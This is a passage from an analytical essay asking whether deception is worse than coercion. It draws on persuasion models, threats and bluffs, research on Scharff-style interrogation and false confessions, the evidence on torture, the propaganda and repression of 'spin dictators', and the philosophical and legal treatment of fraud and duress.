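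The calculation also depends on the prosecutor knowing what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, although the judge does. A small mistake can ruin his plan. If he assumes 30% and the true figure is 25%, his investigation incriminates 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. The judge then puts the chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty at 44% and acquits everyone.

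Judges may also hate convicting the innocent more than they hate acquitting the guilty. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can still gain from persuading an extremely loss-averse judge, who feels losses such as a wrongful conviction much more strongly than gains, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion. In a simplified example, a judge who minds a wrongful conviction twice as much as a wrongful acquittal convicts only if she is at least two thirds sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then incriminate at most 15 innocent people alongside the 30 guilty ones, for a conviction rate of 45%. If he thinks 50% certainty will satisfy her and incriminates 30 innocent people, she convicts no one.

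The judge in these models is idealised. The neighbour doesn't know how often kindly men invent bank failures, and she can't calculate the right amount of suspicion. Machiavelli's remark about people absorbed in their immediate needs describes her better than Bayes' rule does. But the models show which mistakes a liar relies on, and she can easily correct some of them. If she always rings the bank before moving money, she doesn't have to judge the man's character.

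### Threats and bluffs

A threat can work on someone who understands it perfectly. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and an incorrect one 0. Without further evidence, acquitting a defendant is worth 0.7 to her on average and convicting is worth 0.3. Suppose the prosecutor offers no evidence but threatens to punish her for every acquittal. If the punishment would lower her payoff by more than 0.4, she convicts all 100 defendants, though she still correctly believes that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions than any honest investigation could bring him. The judge's intelligence doesn't protect her, and it may even help him, because an intelligent judge is less likely to misunderstand the threat.

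Sometimes a person needs to deceive one target in order to put pressure on another. Noggle discusses a case from Joel Rudinow's 1978 article in which a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. He later returns with policemen who have talked him down and think he should stay overnight, and the clinic admits him. The officer knows exactly what Smith is doing but has no real alternative. The policemen do have alternatives, so the plan depends on their not knowing what he is doing, and it might have failed if they had overheard the earlier conversation.

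A bluff is a deceptive threat. Suppose a robber points an unloaded gun at a woman and demands her purse, and she hands it over. On Nozick's conditions he coerces her, since she finds the threat credible and gives in because of it. He also deceives her, because he wants her to believe falsely that he can shoot. If the bluff works, her experience is the same as if the gun were loaded.

A bluffer avoids the cost of punishment, but he has to back down if the target refuses. In the earlier illustration, a real threat cost 25, of which 10 was for punishing the 20% who refused. Suppose that backing down would cost the man 40, because nobody would take his next threat seriously. If 20% still refused, a bluff would cost 10 for watching, 5 for retaliation and 8 for backing down, a total of 23, which is only 2 less than a real threat. Bluffing is worthwhile mainly for people who can't punish, or who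 won't meet the target again.

A bluff can be about what a person is able to do or what he is willing to do. A woman who looks closely at the robber's gun might notice that it is a toy, but she would find it much harder to check whether a man with a real gun would use it. Richard Nixon tried a bluff about willingness during the Vietnam War, according to the memoir of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which Ribbonfarm quotes. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he was so obsessed with communism that nobody could restrain him, and that he might do anything, even use nuclear weapons. He called this the "Madman Theory" and predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

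Nixon's nuclear weapons were real, so he was bluffing only about his state of mind. But a sane president who wants to end a war has as much reason as a mad one to spread rumours that he is mad, and an opponent who realises this will learn little from them. Ho Chi Minh died in September 1969 without having come to Paris to beg for peace, and the two sides didn't sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

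## What do interrogation and dictatorship show about the two methods?

Interrogators and dictators can threaten people much more easily than ordinary people can. If some of them have chosen to deceive people anyway, that is some evidence that deception has advantages even for those who could easily use threats.

### Hanns Scharff and the Gestapo

During the Second World War, Hanns Scharff questioned more than 500 captured American and British fighter pilots for the Luftwaffe, the German air force, at its interrogation centre in Oberursel, near Frankfurt. By most accounts he never used violence. He joked with prisoners, shared food with them and took them for walks in the woods. He liked to begin by asking something he already knew, explaining that he had it all on file but his superiors wanted to hear it from the prisoner. He then answered several of his own questions. When he came to something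 he didn't know, the pilot often told him, thinking it was in the file too. Hubert Zemke, an American colonel, was sure that Scharff had got something out of him but said, "I haven't the slightest idea what."

*Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) describes a set of tactics that psychologists have since developed from Scharff's approach. The tactics rely on taking the prisoner's perspective. A prisoner who wants to give away as little as possible may say little, try to work out what the interrogator is after and withhold it, and not bother hiding what the interrogator already knows. To get him talking, the interrogator is friendly and asks hardly any questions. To hide what he is after, the interrogator makes claims for the prisoner to confirm or deny, and treats anything new as familiar or unimportant. For example, to find out whether an attack will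 happen in December, he can mention "the December attack" in passing and see whether the prisoner corrects him. He also creates what May and Granhag call the "illusion of knowing it all", so that the prisoner sees no point in keeping quiet.

Scharff needed a lot of real knowledge to create this illusion. AVweb's *Short Final* describes the painstakingly compiled dossiers and word-for-word radio intercepts that he used to shock prisoners. Other people had to collect this material before he could have his pleasant conversations, so his method took little effort only for an organisation that already had the files.

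Scharff also benefited from his prisoners' fear. The interrogators at Oberursel commonly isolated new arrivals and warned them that anyone who gave only his name, rank and number might be a spy, in which case the Luftwaffe would have to hand him over to the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. Scharff reportedly used this warning himself. He presented himself as an ally who wanted to send the prisoner safely to an ordinary prison camp, but couldn't do so without a few details to prove that the man was a real airman. This offer of help was attractive because prisoners were terrified of the Gestapo. Scharff's friendly warning was really a threat if he and his colleagues could decide whether the Gestapo got involved.

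A British military court tried five officers from the centre in 1945, although Scharff was not one of them. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Erich Killinger and four others* (1948), the prosecution alleged that staff had overheated prisoners' cells to make them talk. The court convicted three officers and sentenced them to between three and five years in prison. The prosecutor also alleged prolonged solitary confinement and threats to hand prisoners to the Gestapo, but he withdrew both allegations after consulting a defence officer, so the court never ruled on them. The court agreed with the defence that it was lawful to trick prisoners into giving information under the Geneva Convention of 1929, which prohibited threats against prisoners who refused to answer.

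The stories about Scharff come largely from his own recollections and those of pilots who liked him. Nobody can now find out how many of the pilots would have talked without the threat of the Gestapo, so his record is better evidence that fear combined with friendliness works than that friendliness works alone.

### Testing Scharff's tactics

Experiments can remove the fear. The usual design comes from *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first test of Scharff's technique. In that study, 93 participants learned about a planned terrorist attack and were then interviewed, with instructions to reveal neither too much nor too little. Researchers typically compare Scharff's tactics with the "direct approach", a mix of open-ended and specific questions that is the most common method in real intelligence interviews.

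May and Granhag report that Scharff's tactics did better than direct questions on every important measure in these earlier studies. They produced more new information, and participants found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to know. Participants also underestimated how much new information they had given away, whereas those who faced direct questions overestimated it. This could be very useful to an intelligence service, because a source who doesn't realise what he has revealed can't warn his friends about it.

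May and Granhag's study tested two ways of creating the illusion of knowing it all. In the first experiment, 60 people, most of them psychology students, memorised details on 14 themes about an invented terrorist group and then phoned a police contact. Each played a source who sympathised with the group but needed help from the police. The interviewer asked how they were, showed understanding for their situation, and went through what the police knew about seven of the themes. In half of the calls, the interviewer first claimed to have most of the important information already, while in the rest the interviewer went straight to listing what the police knew. A staged phone call then interrupted the conversation, and the participants filled in a questionnaire.

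The participants thought the interviewer knew more when the interviewer hadn't claimed to know anything in particular. In a second experiment, another 60 people were also less likely to look for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge if they hadn't heard the claim. May and Granhag had predicted this, reasoning that a boast gives people something to test. The interviewer could therefore mislead people more effectively by listing true facts than by exaggerating. But these calls ended before the participants could reveal anything, so the study measured only the impression the interviewer made.

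*A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* (Luke, 2020) combined the results of the experiments on Scharff's methods. Luke concluded that the technique gets more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed. He also noted that researchers hadn't yet tested some of Scharff's methods and needed measures more closely related to practical outcomes.

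The technique may be less effective when police officers use it. The Canadian police magazine Blue Line reports a study in which officers trained in the technique hid their interests better than untrained officers but gathered no more information about the planned attack. Both groups' sources were equally willing to talk to them again. If this is typical, the technique's main advantage in practice may be that it hides what officers are interested in.

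The experiments don't directly compare deception with coercion, because they test deception against plain questions and nobody threatens or hurts the participants. The participants are also volunteers playing a part, and *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* explains that researchers usually give them a motive to cooperate as well as a motive to hold back. A captured pilot determined to say nothing might respond differently.

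### Confessions

Researchers have studied pressure more often in police interviews, where the aim is usually a confession. Christian Meissner and colleagues reviewed this research in 2012, and Meissner also co-wrote an updated review, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 review compares two styles of interview. In the accusatorial style, common in the United States, the interrogator assumes that the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. He may reject denials, exaggerate how serious the situation is, lie about the evidence, or suggest that the crime was understandable. In the information-gathering style, adopted by Britain and several other countries, the interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then compares it with the evidence.

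The 2024 review covers 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. Accusatorial interviews produced many more false confessions than information-gathering ones, with an odds ratio of 4.41. If, say, 10% of innocent people confessed in information-gathering interviews, about 33% would confess in accusatorial ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.77 to 10.97, so on the same assumption the accusatorial rate could plausibly be from 16% to 55%.

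Accusatorial interviews seemed to get fewer true confessions than information-gathering ones, with an odds ratio of 0.55, although the interval from 0.29 to 1.05 means there may have been no difference. If 60% of guilty people confessed in information-gathering interviews, the estimate would imply that about 45% would confess in accusatorial ones. Catlin and colleagues rate their certainty as moderate for the finding on false confessions and low for the one on true confessions.

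Accusatorial interviews involve deception as well as coercion, so their worse results can't be attributed to coercion alone. Catlin and colleagues tried to separate the tactics. Compared with information-gathering, the odds of a false confession were about 4.5 times higher when interrogators used ploys involving evidence, such as claiming to have proof that didn't exist. They were 4.7 times higher with other accusatorial methods and four times higher when interrogators played down the crime. The statistical model behind this breakdown was less consistent than the main one, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But lying to suspects about evidence doesn't seem any safer than pressuring them, and it also reduced true confessions.

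Most of these studies used American college students, who had much less to lose than a murder suspect. In real interrogations, researchers can count the confessions but usually don't know which ones are true. According to the protocol for the 2024 review, the field studies that Meissner and colleagues examined in 2012 found more confessions with either style than with direct questioning, but couldn't show how many of the people who confessed were guilty.

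Police can't reliably tell true confessions from false ones. In one study that Catlin and colleagues describe, prisoners recorded a true confession to their own crime and a false confession to an invented one. Police officers who judged the recordings were more confident than college students but no more accurate, and both groups did poorly.

Catlin and colleagues recount the case of Medell Banks, an American who confessed after days of intense questioning that his estranged wife had given birth to a baby and that it was buried near his property. He went to prison. Doctors later found that she had been unable to become pregnant, so the baby had never existed. His interrogators made him say what they wanted but learned nothing from it.

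### Torture

An interrogator who hurts a prisoner for the code to a safe can try the code immediately. If he wants the names of accomplices, he may need weeks to check the answer, and meanwhile the prisoner has a reason to say whatever will stop the pain. A prisoner who doesn't know the answer can't stop the pain by telling the truth. Torture should therefore work best when the prisoner knows the answer and the interrogator can check it quickly.

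No researcher could ethically compare the two methods in an experiment, so the best evidence comes from archives. In 2014, the US Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's secret detention programme, based on millions of pages of the agency's records. It said that seven of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques" gave no intelligence while in CIA custody, and that others invented information. The CIA replied that its detainees had provided valuable intelligence, but that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. That uncertainty affects both sides, because the CIA didn't choose at random which detainees to treat harshly.

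The political scientist Ron Hassner found evidence more favourable to torture's effectiveness in the records of the Spanish Inquisition. What people said under torture about other suspects and events often matched what untortured witnesses said. But the inquisitors worked slowly, already knew a great deal, and distrusted what people said under torture until they could compare it with other testimony. Torture was at best one part of a large and expensive system for gathering and checking information, so Hassner's findings don't suggest that it is a quick way to get information in an emergency.

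Some professionals have objected to torture on practical grounds. MI5's *Bad Nenndorf* recounts an incident in September 1940, when a visiting War Office interrogator hit a double agent codenamed TATE at Camp 020, a British interrogation centre for suspected spies. The commandant, Robin Stephens, threw the visitor out. Guy Liddell, a future deputy head of MI5, wrote in his diary that apart from the moral issue, he was convinced that "these Gestapo methods do not pay in the long run." He probably meant it, since he wasn't writing for publication, but this is only one experienced man's opinion.

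### Dictators who want to look competent

Twentieth-century dictators often publicised their brutality to frighten opponents. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya boasted that his enemies had been "executed on television". In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Guriev and Treisman argue that many more recent rulers, such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin early in his rule of Russia, have depended mainly on convincing citizens that they govern well. Guriev and Treisman later renamed these rulers "spin dictators", a term Guriev says is easier to communicate (Democracy Paradox, *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators*, 2023).

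In their theory, a small, informed elite can tell whether the ruler is competent. Other citizens see only their own living standards, the messages in the state media, and any criticism that the elite manages to publish. If these citizens conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. An incompetent ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence, or police who can put down a revolt. He pays for these with taxes, which lower the living standards that citizens judge him by.

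In a made-up example, citizens initially think the ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and they revolt if they come to think incompetence is more likely. They never hear the elite criticise a competent ruler, and they believe an incompetent one silences the elite half of the time. If they hear no criticism, then by Bayes' rule their estimate of the chance that he is competent rises from 50% to 67%. They are reasoning correctly, but if he is incompetent and has silenced the elite, they have become more confident in a falsehood.

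His new reputation protects him from moderately bad news. Suppose a mild recession happens in 40% of years under competent rulers and 60% under incompetent ones. The elite's silence has raised the chance that he is competent to 67%, so a mild recession lowers it only to 57%, and he survives. Without that boost, the recession would lower the chance to 40%, and the citizens would revolt. A severe slump that is four times as likely under an incompetent ruler would lower it from 67% to 33%, and he would need the police to save him. This fits the formal model's prediction that incompetent dictators can survive if economic shocks aren't too large.

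In that model, censorship and buying off the elite are alternatives, and both make propaganda more useful because nobody contradicts it. Police repression is an alternative to all three, since a ruler who can defeat any revolt doesn't need people to admire him. He will prefer manipulation when he can silence the elite cheaply and the economy is doing fairly well. Guriev and Treisman add that open violence would undermine the manipulation by damaging the ruler's image as an able leader.

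They also collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democratic country for at least five years. They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, truth commissions and newspapers, and grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took office.

| Share of dictators with | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
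| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Fewer civil wars and recent dictators' shorter time in power don't fully explain the fall in killings. When Guriev and Treisman looked only at leaders who served ten years or less and faced no civil war or major insurgency, the share with more than 10 killings a year still fell from 61% for the 1970s group to 17% for the 2000s group. They note that human rights monitoring has improved, so the real decline may be larger than the recorded one. But they also say that recent dictators try harder to hide their violence, which could make the decline look larger than it is.

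Less violent rulers also tended to do better after leaving office. Among leaders with no recorded political killings, 36% faced exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 86% of those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year. This fits the idea that violence harms rulers later, but Guriev and Treisman don't claim that it caused the difference. Dictators who face dangerous enemies may kill more people and also be more likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed themselves.

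Guriev and Treisman attribute the decline in violence mainly to economic modernisation, and especially to the spread of higher education, which makes crude repression harder. But education should also make deception harder. In Gallup World Poll data, they found that highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their governments than other citizens are, and more aware of censorship, so a ruler with more graduates has more people to silence.

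The data measure how violent these regimes were, but not what their propaganda cost or how many people believed it. The regimes also still used coercion. When an aide suggested using death threats against a television magnate, Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, rejected the idea. "Remember why Pinochet had his problems," he said. The government instead stripped the man of his citizenship, so he could no longer own a television station. Viewers may never have noticed that this was repression.

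### When lying isn't enough

Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025) argue in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* that repression and propaganda work better together, because persuasion is more effective when the regime's opponents face harsher repression. Political scientists often treat the two as separate tools that a ruler can choose between.

A threat too weak to change someone's decision on its own can still make them easier to persuade. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0, and the prosecutor's best honest investigation leads her to convict 60 of 100 defendants although only 30 are guilty. Suppose he also threatens her with a punishment worth 0.2 for every acquittal. Without evidence, she would still acquit everyone, because acquitting is worth 0.5 to her on average and convicting only 0.3. But the threat lowers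 the probability of guilt she needs to convict from 50% to 40%. He can now choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 45 innocent ones, and she convicts all 75. Similarly, a citizen who is nervous about joining a protest needs less convincing to stay at home.

Data from Russia fit this view better than the view that propaganda replaces repression. After opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020 and arrested in January 2021, repression increased more in regions that had manipulated their COVID-19 statistics more. The manipulation also did harm, since people who had received false information were less likely to follow pandemic restrictions.

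Gitmez and colleagues also find that propaganda is less effective in diverse societies, so regimes there have to rely more on repression. In *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, Sonin (2025) shows that its effect also depends on how citizens share information. In his model, propaganda has the greatest impact when information hardly spreads or spreads almost perfectly. This makes it hard to generalize about how much a ruler gains by lying.

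Some regimes that relied on deception have returned to open repression. Guriev and Treisman mention Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. Russia is a clearer case. Guriev wrote in Project Syndicate that when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 failed to bring a quick victory, Putin completely abandoned the spin model for one based on fear, censorship and crude repression. The authorities closed independent media, and courts sentenced opposition politicians to between eight and 25 years in prison. Treisman (2025) still maintains in *Autocrats don’t act like Hitler or Stalin anymore* that today's autocrats gain support through the media rather than open violence. That may be true of most of them, but Russia had been one of the main examples of the spin model.

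Such reversals may happen because persuasion becomes harder as people's opinion of a ruler falls. If only 10 of the 100 defendants were guilty, the prosecutor's best honest investigation would get just 20 convictions. A threat could still get all 100, but the judge's loss from the punishment would have to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.4. A ruler who has lost a great deal of trust may likewise have to threaten harsher punishment to frighten people, but he may no longer be able to get what he needs by persuading them.

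Both methods can also leave the ruler badly informed. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, re-examine Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression makes an autocrat less secure because frightened people hide their discontent. Censorship should create a similar problem because it silences critics the ruler might have learned from. Guriev blames a lack of critical feedback for Putin's mistaken belief that he could win quickly in Ukraine.

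## Is deceiving someone worse than coercing them?

Mahon thinks deceiving someone is worse than coercing them if the harm is equal. For example, if one man gets your wallet by threatening you, another gets it by lying to you, and you end up equally badly off, he thinks the liar has treated you worse. Mahon says many philosophers assume the opposite, usually without argument. The harm has to be equal because coercion that does more damage can seem worse for that reason alone. Most people would rather live under a ruler who lies to them than under one who shoots his critics, but the ruler who shoots people also does more damage, so this preference doesn't show that lying is the lesser wrong.

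Whether deception is worse than coercion shouldn't be settled by how we define the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Allen Wood, who argues that words like "coercion" and "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to objective facts about what someone did, so that we can then ask whether it was wrong. Joseph Betz, Bok's critic, instead defines lying as deception that violates a person's right to the truth, so for him no lie can be justified.

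### Why fraud might be worse

In *De Officiis*, his book on duties, Cicero says that people can do wrong by force, like the lion, or by fraud, like the fox. He thinks both are unworthy of a human being, but that "fraud is the more contemptible". He doesn't explain why, though he adds that the most flagrant injustice is that of the hypocrite, who tries to look virtuous just when he is being most false. He may think fraud is worse because it exploits people's trust, which force doesn't rely on.

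Jovan Babić has a different argument, which Mahon adopts. A bank teller with a gun to her head knows she is carrying out the robber's will, so she can look for a chance to fight back, run or hide. Someone who gives a con artist money for a church roof doesn't know there is anything to resist. Babić concludes that the deceived person is "utterly and totally helpless". This is an exaggeration, since the donor could ring the church to check. And a prisoner in a locked cell may understand her situation perfectly but be unable to do anything about it.

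In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) explains why Kant thought lying was worse in itself than coercion. She says physical coercion treats someone's person as a tool, while a lie treats their reason as one, because the liar works out what to say so that the other person will decide as he wants. Massimo Renzo similarly thinks manipulation turns people's ability to act for reasons against them.

The contrast with deception is clear if the man next door grips his neighbour's wrist and drags the pen across the paper, because he doesn't need her to think at all. It is less clear if he threatens her. A threat works only if she can see that signing is better than getting hurt, so it uses her reason too. But the threat gives her a real reason to sign, while the story about the failing bank gives her a false one. Good reasoning can still help her find the best way out of a threat, but if she believes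 his lie, reasoning well from it leads her to the bank, as he intended. This seems to be the best argument that deception is worse.

### Why coercion might be worse

Threats hurt people even when nobody carries them out. If a robber and a swindler each take £50, the robber does more harm, because his victim also thought she might die. Mahon counts emotional harm, so the swindler would have to take more, perhaps much more, to make the cases equal. If he takes thousands of pounds, it is no longer obvious that the robber is worse. The common view that robbery is worse than swindling may therefore be mainly a judgement about fear and danger.

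In practice, though, threats usually bring fear and danger. Korsgaard points out that coercion, unlike lying, risks injuring someone, which is a separate wrong, and that lying will often be the better option for this reason. People also seem to take manipulation less seriously than violence. *Manipulative Actions* observes that ordinarily decent people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and families. But they may just be lenient about a wrong that they commit themselves.

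Coercion can also make people knowingly betray what they care about. In an example of Aristotle's that Mahon discusses, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something shameful. The man has to choose to do it and then live with having chosen it. A liar usually has to work with what his target already wants. The neighbour moves her savings because she wants to keep them safe. A deceived person can still do something terrible without knowingly choosing it, such as killing a sick man with a drink meant to save him.

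A lie is also easier to undo than a threat. If the neighbour's son tells her in time that her bank is sound, she can keep her money and come to no harm. If the man is threatening to beat her, learning more about the threat doesn't remove it.

Mahon's second argument is that coercion can be right in situations where lying would be wrong. Henry Sidgwick had thought it would be strange if we could kill in self-defence but not lie, and Bok argued along the same lines. Betz replied with a case in which police have surrounded a murderer in a house. He says they may storm the house, and even kill the murderer if he fights back, but may not get him to surrender by falsely promising not to prosecute him for murder. Mahon explains the difference by arguing that everyone, including the murderer, could agree to a rule that allows force against people who endanger innocent lives, but nobody can agree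 to be deceived, because the deception would then fail.

Betz's case is less persuasive if we change the lie. A false official promise makes the next fugitive less likely to surrender, and the negotiators who defend Betz's position do so partly because they need people to trust them. Suppose the police could instead end the siege by falsely telling the man that his accomplice had given up. It would be odd to shoot him to avoid telling that lie, and he would presumably rather be lied to than shot.

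Mahon's explanation also applies a stricter standard to deception than to force. The murderer agrees to a general rule about force, not to the particular bullet, and he could likewise agree to a general rule that people may lie to murderers. Korsgaard shows that such lies could work even if everyone had publicly announced that they would lie to murderers. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Korsgaard assumes that he hides his purpose, so he would believe your answer because he thinks you don't know that he is a murderer.

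### Korsgaard's argument that they are wrong for the same reason

Korsgaard's reading of Kant gives an argument against both methods, which has roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, ignoring her capacity to choose her own ends.
2. We treat her merely as a means if we act towards her in a way that she can't possibly assent to.
3. She can assent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.
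4. Deception depends on her not knowing, and coercion depends on her not having the power.
5. She therefore can't assent to either, and both are wrong.

The second step is about what a person can agree to, not what she would agree to. If you steal something I was planning to give you, I may not mind, but you still gave me no chance to agree.

Korsgaard illustrates the fourth step with a man who asks for a loan and falsely promises to repay it next week. The lender knows he is lying but wants him to have the money anyway. If she tells him to forget the promise, she is giving him a present. If she says nothing and hands over the money, she is only pretending to accept his promise, because she can't really accept a promise she knows is false.

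A threat that the victim fully understands is a harder case for Korsgaard. The neighbour knows that the man will hurt her unless she signs over her savings, and she decides to sign, so she seems to have knowledge and a choice. Korsgaard can answer that the neighbour chooses whether to sign but doesn't control the terms. If the neighbour could make him withdraw the threat and gave him her savings anyway, the money would be a gift.

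But people often have no control over the terms in ordinary bargaining either. A buyer can't stop a seller from saying he will sell his house to someone else unless she pays £300,000. To explain why the seller does nothing wrong, we have to add that the buyer has no right to the house, whereas the neighbour has a right not to be beaten. The argument therefore needs an account of what people are entitled to, just as Wertheimer's account of threats does.

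A gunman also can't assent when a police officer threatens to shoot him unless he drops his weapon. Korsgaard's solution is to treat the ban on coercion and deception as an ideal that we may depart from when dealing with evil, provided we never do something that others in the same position couldn't also do. On this view you may lie to the murderer at the door, although Kant said you may not. She adds that kicking him off the porch, if you can do it without seriously hurting him, is better than lying because it treats him "more like a human being".

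This exception doesn't cover kind lies told to innocent people. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) describe a soldier coming home from Iraq who asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend makes up a story about needing his help there, and the husband is delighted to find his wife arriving. He couldn't have assented to the lie, because it worked only while he didn't know the story was false. His delight shows that he would have assented, but Korsgaard's argument depends on whether he could have, so it counts the lie as wrong.

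Korsgaard might accept this result, since she thinks Kant disapproves even of tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction we want. But the friend at the airport has nothing to apologise for, whereas people who tell a justified lie, as Korsgaard observes in *What's Wrong with Lying?*, usually feel guilty and may want to apologise once they no longer need the lie.

Perhaps people can agree in advance to certain kinds of deception, though Korsgaard doubts it. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is dying, but if she later asks whether she is, she can't be sure the answer is true. This problem is less serious when the deception is rare and the agreement vague. The husband could tell his friends that he loves surprises and, six months later, still believe the story about the airport. Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong because it sets up unfair terms for people's dealings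 with one another. This account seems to fit the case better, since friends usually accept an occasional surprise as part of friendship.

Recent writers on manipulation disagree about how much such cases need excusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cohen's view that manipulation isn't typically bad, and only seems so because we think of extreme examples. He points out that people constantly use non-rational influence to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkwardness. Marcia Baron's view is closer to common sense. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel and others only outweigh. The surprise at the airport seems to cancel it, while the lie to the besieged murderer seems only to outweigh it, because the police should still use an honest method if one would work as well.

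Noggle thinks that all manipulation works by causing mistakes, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad. This explains why the husband's brief and happy mistake hardly matters. But a woman who has lost her savings to a swindler usually feels violated, and "I made a mistake" doesn't describe that feeling very well.

### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss denies that the value of autonomy has much to do with why deception and manipulation are wrong. According to Martin and Strudler, her main argument is that a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances, and deception doesn't prevent her from doing that. So if deception is wrong, it must be for some reason other than undermining her autonomy. Buss also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject manipulation, because courtship often involves it and may even require it.

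One of her examples is Kierkegaard's story of Johannes, who deceives Cordelia about his love and his intentions and abandons her once she falls in love with him. Cordelia chooses to commit herself to him and thinks the choice expresses her deepest values. Martin and Strudler reply that it doesn't express them, because the man she thinks she is choosing doesn't exist.

Martin and Strudler accept that people can act autonomously on false beliefs. Columbus was wrong about reaching India, but he knew he was taking a gamble. If he had instead ignored the evidence and trusted an astrologer, the error would have been his own fault. He would have chosen autonomously in both cases. But Cordelia was neither careless nor taking a reasonable gamble, because Johannes had misled her about what was at stake. Martin and Strudler therefore propose that the deeper a person's error, the less autonomous her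 choice, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

By this principle, an innocent accident could reduce someone's autonomy as much as a lie. Martin and Strudler accept this. They imagine a person who accidentally becomes a brain in a vat and keeps choosing pancakes that don't exist. They explain what is special about deception by adding that Cordelia trusted Johannes, which gave him control over what she believed about him, and that he abused that control.

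Buss's first step also seems to apply to threats. The neighbour who signs to avoid a beating makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances, so by the same reasoning the man hasn't undermined her autonomy. Either autonomy doesn't explain what is wrong with threats or lies, or it involves more than choosing sensibly. The first possibility would fit Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, such as the neighbour's right to her savings. The second seems more plausible. To run their own lives, people need some control over the situations in which they choose, which threats can take away, and knowledge of what those situations are, which lies can take away.

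### Fraud and duress in contract law

The law has long recognised both deception and coercion as problems. Cicero thought it obvious that promises don't bind us if someone got them by intimidation or false pretences, and he noted that Roman law cancelled most such promises. In modern contract law, "duress" means wrongful coercion.

In *Fairbanks v. Snow*, a Massachusetts case from 1887 that Mahon discusses, a wife had signed a promise to pay money because her husband threatened her. The judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes, said that if someone had forced her hand across the paper, there would have been no contract, because signing wouldn't have been her act. If someone signs because of a threat or a fraud, there is usually a contract, but it is voidable, which means the victim can cancel it.

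Some lies have the same legal effect as seizing a person's hand and forcing it to sign. If the man tells his neighbour that the transfer form is a petition about parking, and she has no reasonable chance to find out what it really is, she hasn't agreed to transfer anything. If he lies about the bank instead, she knows she is signing a transfer but is mistaken about the reason for it, so the contract is voidable.

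When someone claims she agreed to a contract under duress, American courts generally ask whether the threat was improper and whether it left her any reasonable alternative. For misrepresentation, they ask whether she relied on the false statement and was justified in doing so. If the statement was important enough, she may be able to cancel the contract even if the speaker believed it. This rule protects the quality of her consent, since the speaker may have been honest.

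The victim usually has to act within a reasonable time, which generally starts when the threat ends in cases of duress and when she learns the truth in cases of fraud. This fits an observation by the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, which Mahon quotes, that a victim of open duress is often frightened but at least knows what is happening, while a victim of fraud loses the chance to respond at the time. Shiffrin adds that people may later feel humiliated at having been fooled.

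### Do concealment and cheapness matter?

Unlike someone facing an open threat, the target of a successful lie doesn't know she has a reason to refuse, complain or ask for help until she discovers the lie. Other people are also less likely to step in, because she doesn't seem frightened. So concealment takes away protections she would otherwise have had, and this is a wrong in addition to the loss of her money.

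But coercion can take away the same protections. A blackmail victim knows what is happening to her, but she can't ask for help without risking exposure. And someone who discovers a lie within an hour may be freer to complain than someone who has been intimidated for years. If the harm is equal, deception is usually somewhat worse than coercion because it involves concealment and false reasons. This difference is small compared with the harm that violence does, so in most real cases a violent threat is still worse than a lie told to get the same money.

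Being easy to spread doesn't make a lie worse for each person who hears it. Suppose a swindler sends the same letter to 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 sends him £200. He has 100 victims and £20,000, but he has wronged each victim no more than if he had written to that person alone. The total harm is greater, though, and he is less likely to be stopped, because many people won't report a loss of £200 and the police may never realise how much he has taken. This is a reason to put more effort into preventing deceptions that are easy to spread, even if each one is fairly minor.

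Deception on this scale can also harm the people who don't believe it. Wright (2019) argues that consent has to be informed as well as uncoerced, and that people can't be informed unless they can reasonably trust certain sources of expert knowledge. If the letters appear to come from a bank, the 99,900 people who throw them away may throw away the next genuine warning from their own bank.

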